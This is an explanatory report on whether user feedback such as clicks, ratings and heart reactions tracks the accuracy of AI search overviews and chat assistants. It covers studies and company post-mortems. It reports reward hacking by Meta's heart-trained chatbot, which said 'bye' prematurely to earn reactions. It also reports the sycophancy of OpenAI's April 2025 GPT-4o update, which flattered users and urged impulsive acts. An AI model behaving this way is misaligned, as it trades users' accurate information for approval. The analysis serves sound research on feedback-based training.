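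- how long and how often the AI overview was on the user's screen;
- the same for the ordinary results;
- which results the user clicked, at what rank and for how long;
- the user's next query, if there was one.

A pop-up under the overview asked users to rate their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5 and then choose reasons from a list. The reasons quoted in the paper are "Relevant", "Comprehensive", "Trustworthy", "Too Verbose" and "Not What I Wanted". "Trustworthy" is the closest to correctness, but it describes the user's confidence in the answer. The dataset has no reference answers for checking whether users judged correctness accurately. Wang and colleagues call the satisfaction ratings "ground truth".

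They then trained a language model, STaRS, to predict the ratings. It reads the query, the overview and the user's behaviour, decides whether each action suggests satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, and gives an overall score. During training, one part of its reward was

1 − |predicted rating − actual rating| / 4

so a prediction of 4 for a user who answered 2 earned 0.5. The other part depended on whether it interpreted individual actions in the same way as a larger model. Neither part depended on whether the overview was correct.

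The table shows how closely different predictions matched the ratings on 1,318 queries kept out of training. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Whether sources supported the overview (four automatic checkers) | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Whether the overview addressed the query (three automatic checkers) | 0.23 to 0.32 |
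| A rule based on clicks and rephrased queries | 0.18 |
| A rule based on dwell time | 0.29 |
| A language model reading only the query and overview | 0.37 at best |
| Conventional machine learning with behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 at best |
| STaRS | 0.46 |

STaRS made the best predictions, but their correlation of 0.46 with the ratings means that they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21). On average, they were off by 1.1 points on the five-point scale. STaRS also used the content of the overview, so its accuracy was only partly due to the behaviour data. In a version without the special training, removing the behaviour data lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35.

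The results are weak partly because familiar signals become ambiguous when an overview is present. Someone who spends a minute on a linked page may be looking for something the overview left out, or may have become curious about a related subject after reading it. One user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 43 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The second query apparently built on the overview's advice, but a traditional rule would treat it as a sign of failure. The user's only complaint was that the overview was too long.

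In the top row of the table, which matters most for accuracy, users' satisfaction had almost no relationship with whether the sources supported the overview. This may be partly because the checkers make mistakes, which would make any real relationship look weaker. Satisfaction was more strongly correlated, at 0.29, with a language model's judgement of correctness made without reference answers. But in a laboratory study of 31 people in the same paper, that correlation was only 0.07.

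Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training the systems that write overviews. If satisfaction really is only weakly related to source support, this training would reward answers for addressing the query but give them little extra reward for being faithful to their sources.

### Citations and users' preferences

Citations could let users check an AI-written answer, but users may also treat their presence as evidence that someone has already checked it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond to citations. Visitors to a public website asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI models with web search and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

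They analysed the votes with a formula that estimates each answer's chance of winning:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = strength of A − strength of B + β × difference in a feature

A positive β means that people tended to vote for the answer with more of a given feature, such as citations. The features are scaled so that they are comparable. Answers with more citations did better (β = 0.21), as did longer answers (β = 0.33).

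For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Between two otherwise equal models, a one-unit advantage in either would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

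This is evidence that people's votes barely distinguished answers that were really supported by their citations from answers that only looked supported. However, the analysis is correlational, and answers with several irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that people liked. The votes also reflected much more than factual accuracy, since only 19% of the questions were simple requests for a fact.

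Another part of the study suggests that users do respond to better information. The researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. People had no significant preference overall, but they preferred the version with search on factual questions. Miroyan and colleagues attribute this to its more precise figures, dates and names. Users can value precise details without checking them, so a preference for precision would favor accurate answers only when the details are usually right.

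Other research on trust is consistent with this. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ding and others, which found that people trust AI answers more when they include citations. Landymore's *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation* mentions a report that only 8% of users double-checked an AI's answer, and an experiment in which people followed the AI nearly 80% of the time when it was wrong. Such rates depend heavily on how difficult the questions are and whether people already know the answers. Pogacar and colleagues found that searchers also defer to ordinary results, but even the worst pages in that experiment contained two correct results. By contrast, someone who reads only a wrong overview may see nothing that disagrees with it.

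### How accurate are the overviews?

The best-known accuracy test is one the AI company Oumi ran for The New York Times. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, Oumi put 4,326 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was answering the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second.

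Answers became harder to verify at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in the first round and 56% in the second. Out of every 100 answers, then,

- in October, 85 × 0.63 ≈ 54 were both correct and fully supported;
- in February, 91 × 0.44 ≈ 40 were.

A careful user who opened every link would therefore have confirmed fewer answers after the upgrade, even though more of them were right.

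Some of the errors would be hard to detect without knowing the answer. One overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, and cited sources that disagreed. Another found the right tourism website but named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Either answer would satisfy someone who was just curious.

Google said the test had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. SimpleQA's questions are also unusually hard, since its designers kept only those that at least one AI model had got wrong. But they have short, settled answers, unlike many health questions. Oumi checked Google's answers with its own AI model, which can also make mistakes. Google may also give different overviews for the same query seconds apart.

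These objections matter more for estimates of the total number of errors. In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims repeats an estimate of more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, calculated by applying a 10% error rate to all of Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year. But overviews appeared on only 18% of searches in the 2025 click data and 42% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Using those shares would reduce the estimate to between 10 million and 24 million an hour, which would still assume that ordinary queries are as difficult as SimpleQA's.

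Oumi also didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compares AI overviews with ordinary search engines on yes-or-no questions in Chinese, many of them about health. The overviews weren't clearly more accurate. Excluding uncertain answers, they were right more than 82% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" but less than 60% of the time when it was "no". White found the same skew in Bing's results. One likely reason is that a model summarising pages that mostly support "yes" will tend to give that answer too.

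### An audit against physicians' standards

The most detailed recent evidence on health comes from Agnoli and colleagues, who in September 2026 sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI developed with physicians. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

Physicians had written a list of criteria for each question, with positive points for content a good answer should include and negative points for harmful or misleading content. Suppose three pieces of advice are worth 7, 5 and 8 points, and a dangerous claim is worth −8. An overview with the first two pieces of advice scores 12 / 20 = 60%. If it also makes the dangerous claim, it scores 4 / 20 = 20%. A low score can therefore mean an answer is incomplete, wrong or both.

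The overviews earned 38% of the available points overall, 54% on accuracy and 22% on completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of statements were false. For 2,065 of the overviews, physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of those overviews contained one. In emergencies, 95% of overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency.

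A language model graded the answers, but in an earlier check it agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other. The questions had a median of 31 words, longer than most Google queries. The criteria were designed for chat assistants, which give longer answers. When the researchers repeated the analysis with shorter questions, their main conclusions held.

Google's preference for authoritative health sites carried over only partly to its AI overviews. The overviews cited 44% of the pages in the top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on government and academic sites. Their sources scored slightly lower on four of six measures of credibility.

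The cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the statements that the researchers could check against them (95% confidence interval, 45% to 69%). One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of its cited pages gave that instruction. The measured rate of support varies greatly with the questions and the method of checking. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit that used simpler, non-medical questions and a different AI checker, found that cited pages failed to support only 11% of claims.

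How well sources supported an overview did not predict its combined score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mainly from what it learned in training, or may write an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. In either case, citations would be a poor guide for users deciding whether to believe an answer, and for engineers who measure source support because it is easier to check than correctness.

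### How errors come to light

Accuracy in Oumi's test rose after Google adopted a newer model. The Indian Express and The Decoder link the rise to the new model, and neither mentions users' reactions as a cause. In one of Google's own accuracy tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked without search results, according to Sims. Google may also have used clicks and ratings when it decided to adopt the model, but it could not have learned from them how many answers were false.

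In other cases, outsiders exposed the problem. Sims describes a BBC journalist who published false information in a blog post and found Google repeating it the next day. The journalist could recognise the error, having planted it, but other readers didn't have that advantage.

Courts can also put pressure on Google. In June 2026, a German court held the company liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Like the Chinese regulator's action against Baidu, such a ruling can penalise false answers even when users' behaviour doesn't, but only if someone notices the error and has a reason to sue.

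## User reactions as a training signal for chat assistants

Developers can get more feedback from users of a chat assistant than from people who read an AI overview and leave, because chat users can reply. A user can say that a fix didn't work, ask for a shorter version or press a thumbs-down button. Developers can use these reactions to compare two versions of an assistant, much as search companies use clicks. They can also use the reactions to train the language model that writes the answers.

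OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning. Engineers have the model write responses to a prompt, score them with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

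Training on user reactions changes the answers a chat assistant writes, whereas a search engine can only promote existing pages. If users reward confident or flattering answers, the model can learn to produce them even for questions that no user has rated.

### Chat counterparts of the search signals

Each search signal has a rough counterpart in chat. A user's reaction is evidence of whether an answer is correct only if the user knows enough to react differently to right and wrong answers.

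| Reaction in chat | Closest search signal | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Satisfied click, though a rating is deliberate | Whether the answer is true, at the moment of rating |
| Follow-up correction | None | Which part is wrong, and ideally what is right |
| Rephrased request | Reworded query | That the answer contained an error, and wasn't just too long or off topic |
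| Regenerated answer | Going back to try another result | That the first answer was wrong, or which of two conflicting answers to believe |
| Copying the answer | Last click of a session | That the text is right, before using it |
| Return visits | Sessions per user | That earlier answers proved right or wrong, and that the assistant was responsible |

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a scheme from earlier research that divides users' negative replies into four kinds: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. A correction requires the most knowledge from the user and is the most informative. Replies that call the answer wrong or correct it are the most likely to reveal a factual error, although users also complain about tone and format. Users can also be mistaken. For example,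 someone convinced that cinnamon reverses diabetes may "correct" an assistant that describes the benefit as unclear.

Copying an answer requires the least knowledge from the user. A programmer may copy code to test it, and a patient may copy advice about a remedy and never learn whether it works.

### Few ratings and many silent failures

Most users never press the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also had a language model classify the sentiment of the programmers' messages. The model detected a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, and negative reactions were about seven times as common as positive ones. In a sample that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of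 the time.

Programmers are well placed to notice errors because they can run the code. Even so, Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly incorrect response, or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand.

Their method also removed some potentially useful evidence. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as negative sentiment, so the researchers had it classify only the words the programmer had written. That makes sense for measuring mood, but an error message that appears just after the assistant's fix might be the best evidence in the log of whether the fix was correct. It could also come from a separate problem.

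Other dissatisfied users reveal very little in what they type. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. They tested whether a model could identify which of 824 user messages came straight after such a response, as 17.8% did. One user asked for Instagram profile text for an Apple Watch shop, then typed only "SHORTER".

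They ranked the messages each model flagged from its most confident guess to its least. The model's score was roughly the average share of flagged messages that really did follow a dissatisfying response, measured down that ranking. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best model scored 33.2%. One small model scored 33.1% from the user's message alone and 32.0% from the assistant's response alone, so seeing the user's reaction added almost nothing. GPT-5.1 did score higher with the user's message, but it reached only about 26%. These scores are rough because there were so few conversations. Even a better detector would miss anyone who was happy with a wrong answer, because it would still detect only the kind of dissatisfaction that users had reported.

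Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. They found that in 79% of failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and they sorted these cases into eight types. In one type, the "Confidence Trap", the assistant presents incorrect information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it (*A paradox of AI fluency*, 2026). The conversation looks like a success, and training on it would reinforce the error.

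The 79% shows how much a developer would miss by waiting for complaints. It isn't an estimate of how often people believe false claims, because it covers many kinds of failure, including answers to a question the user didn't ask. Some users also probably noticed the problem and left without saying so.

Potts and Sudhof also replaced the old responses with new ones from three current models. Failures became much less common, but the vast majority of the remaining ones were still invisible. If this holds in real use, better models will give users fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones will be no easier to find from users' reactions.

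### Question-answering systems that learned from users

User feedback can make answers more accurate when users can check them. *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) studied systems that answer a question by highlighting a phrase in a given passage. The user can read the passage and mark the answer right or wrong. The study simulated these marks with existing question-answering datasets, giving the system a reward of 1 for matching the dataset's answer exactly and −0.1 otherwise.

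They first trained a system on just 64 questions with known answers, then let it learn from the simulated feedback. The table shows F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 | 81.6 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions | 21.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 | 17.5 |
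| NewsQA | 20.6 | 1.1 |
| SearchQA | 34.4 | 3.1 |

Feedback more than doubled the score on three datasets but ruined the system on two others, TriviaQA and SearchQA. Gao and colleagues suggest that feedback quality explains much of the difference. Questions in those two datasets were matched to web text automatically, so the simulated user would sometimes have rejected a good answer or approved a bad one. When the researchers began with 1,024 questions instead of 64, feedback improved the score on all six datasets.

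The researchers also reversed some of the marks at random. Reversing 8% did little harm where feedback had worked before, but reversing 20% could make learning fail when the system had started from only 64 questions. Mistakes that came from a shared belief that remedies work would not be random.

Feedback from real users has also improved systems. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a similar system on feedback from thousands of interactions with people who wanted information. It improved over time, including when they moved it to a new subject area. *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (2022) reports that ratings collected after a system's launch made its first answer correct more often, even in a subject area from which it had received no feedback.

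These studies are good evidence that users' reactions can teach a system to do more than please. But a system that extracts phrases is correct when it finds the phrase in the passage that answers the question, even if the passage is wrong. If the passage came from the invented supplement shop, a careful user could rightly approve "cinnamon" as the passage's answer to what reverses diabetes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that passages can be wrong or deceitful and leave that problem to future research.

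### When a reward changes sign

A simple calculation shows why feedback can improve one kind of answer and worsen another. Suppose an assistant can give either a plain correct answer, which earns no particular reaction, or a wrong answer that users find more pleasing. The wrong answer gains b points for being pleasing. With probability d, the user detects the error in time to react, and takes off c points. Its expected reward is

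b − d × c

The correct answer earns 0, so training favours it only if d × c is greater than b. If b is 0.1 and c is 1, users must detect more than 10% of the errors. The detection rates below are also invented.

| Error | Chance that the user detects it in time | Expected reward for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software fix that fails at once | 60% | 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50 |
| Outdated opening hours | 10% | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
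| False claim about a treatment | 2% | 0.10 − 0.02 = +0.08 |

Training would discourage the bad software fix and encourage the false medical claim.

The overall average wouldn't reveal the problem. If 95% of the wrong answers concerned software and 5% concerned medical treatments, the average reward for a wrong answer would be about −0.47, and an engineer could reasonably conclude that users punish errors. But a language model can distinguish the two subjects, so training could still make it more accurate about software and less accurate about medicine.

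The formula also explains why the question-answering systems did so well. A user who can see the passage can detect most errors, so d is high. The answer is a short phrase copied from that passage, which leaves little room for flattery, so b is low. An assistant that writes freely can raise b in many ways, including by sounding confident, agreeing with the user, and adding citations. In Search Arena, citations attracted votes even when they were irrelevant.

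Users sometimes punish correct answers as well. If this happens with probability f, the correct answer has an expected reward of −f × c, and training favours it only if

(d − f) × c > b

If 5% of users give a thumbs-down to the accurate statement that cinnamon's benefit is unclear, the required detection rate rises from 10% to 15%. For the treatment question, where users detect only 2% of errors, f (5%) is now larger than d (2%), so a heavier penalty would increase the wrong answer's advantage. With c at 10, the wrong answer would score 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and the correct one −0.5.

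Developers can add a reward that doesn't depend on users. Suppose an automatic fact-checker catches 20% of false claims about treatments and subtracts 1 point for each one it catches. Ignoring mistaken penalties again, the wrong answer now earns 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12, so training discourages it. If the developer then triples the weight of users' ratings, the wrong answer earns 3 × 0.08 − 0.20 = +0.04, and training favours it again, even though the fact-checker still catches 20% of false claims.

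### Praise and complaints in chat logs

The text of a complaint can give a developer more information than a rating. A user who writes "label the y-axis" tells the developer what a chart was missing. Liu and colleagues tested whether such messages could improve a model, using chats from WildChat and from LMSYS, a dataset collected on a website where people compare models.

In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Detecting this feedback automatically was difficult. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly between positive, negative and no feedback in 55% of cases.

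Praise was a questionable sign of a good response. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found that some users praised the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safety rules. Rewarding every praised response would therefore encourage some of the behaviour the developer had tried to prevent.

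Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. The simplest method encouraged responses that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised. In the others, the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote new responses for the small models to imitate, using either the user's original request alone or both the request and the complaint. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions that people wrote for testing, and WildBench, which draws on longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results with WildChat data, where higher scores are better.

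| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna / Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 / 3.09 | 26.0 / −19.0 |
| Encourage praised responses, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 / 5.08 | 24.3 / 11.7 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 / 5.96 | 28.7 / 56.2 |
| New responses to requests that led to complaints, complaint left out | 6.38 / 5.77 | 28.0 / 51.7 |
| The same, complaint included | 6.86 / 6.32 | 23.4 / 31.8 |

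Including the complaint produced the best scores on the short questions. Both models did better on the complex ones when GPT-4o-mini wasn't given the complaint, and better still when the researchers chose requests at random, ignoring users' reactions. The LMSYS data gave the same result on WildBench and a smaller, less consistent benefit on MT-Bench.

Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Feedback may help mainly with easier tasks, or it may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when the instructions are already clear. Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, so the table doesn't measure what the models learned from users. GPT-4 graded the responses on both tests for general quality, so the scores don't isolate changes in accuracy.

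### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Meta tried a simpler signal on a much larger scale. Users of its Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a response to add a heart, called a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model to get more of these reactions.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to return visits. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. A 10-percentage-point increase in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that earning hearts makes users return, because people who like a product may both give more hearts and stay longer.

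Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of responses. The training had three steps:

1. The researchers assembled a million examples from real conversations, choosing them so that 10% had a heart, and trained a model to predict how likely a response was to receive one.
2. They tested the predictions on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had recorded in A/B tests.
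3. They used the predictions as a reward while training a Llama 3 chat model, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on expert annotators' judgements. The researchers kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3, and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then compared the three resulting chatbots in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

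| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The increase for the middle version was less certain and could have been from about 1% to 19%.

The chatbots became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and began saying goodbye too early. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said "bye" repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

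The number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A warm tone may be part of what people want in such conversations, so the increase could reflect a real improvement for them. Han and colleagues did not report whether factual answers became more or less accurate. They recommend using the predictions alongside separate checks of factuality, because the predictions alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

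The model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since people rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a similar problem with ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

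The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can also favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company published no test of the ratings by themselves, so the case doesn't show how much of the problem they caused.

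Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none that it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy.
- A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

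OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified holding back an update that did well on everything the company had measured. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

As with the Bing bug, short-term measures improved while the product got worse. But ChatGPT's testers apparently enjoyed the responses. That makes the problem harder to detect from behaviour, because there are no repeated queries or other signs of difficulty.

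Users' reactions also helped to correct the mistake. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Flattery is easy to recognise once many people compare examples, but a false statement about a treatment, phrased as calmly as a true one, would be much less likely to provoke a similar response within three days.

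### Launch rules and longer-term signals

After the rollback, OpenAI changed how it decides whether to release a model. It had already tested for hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up, but mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. It now promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new models early.

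The rule on hallucinations matters most for accuracy because it lets staff reject a model that users like. How much it protects users depends on what the tests cover. A test of settled facts, for example, would not show whether a model exaggerates weak evidence about cinnamon.

OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, that it had focused too much on short-term reactions and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This change could reduce flattery if people tire of it, much as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. It could also catch errors people discover after a conversation, such as an investment tip that loses money. But it would do little about a useless remedy if the person taking it never learns that it doesn't work.

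Long-term signals are also hard to connect to particular answers. Han and colleagues warn that return visits are much harder than hearts to predict from individual responses. The programmers in the Google study averaged 97 turns each over nine weeks. If one of them stops using the assistant, the developer has only one sign of dissatisfaction for about 97 exchanges. That sign is also weak, since the correlation between a programmer's average sentiment in one four-week period and returning in the next was only 0.15.

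Developers are still exploring satisfaction as a reward, as in the 2026 proposal from Renmin University and Baidu to train AI overviews on predicted ratings. Potts and Sudhof, whose work comes partly from the company Bigspin AI, propose that developers monitor conversations for the kinds of failure that users don't report. An automated reviewer could detect some of these from the conversation alone, such as when an assistant contradicts its earlier answer without explanation, but it would need medical evidence to detect a false claim about a treatment.
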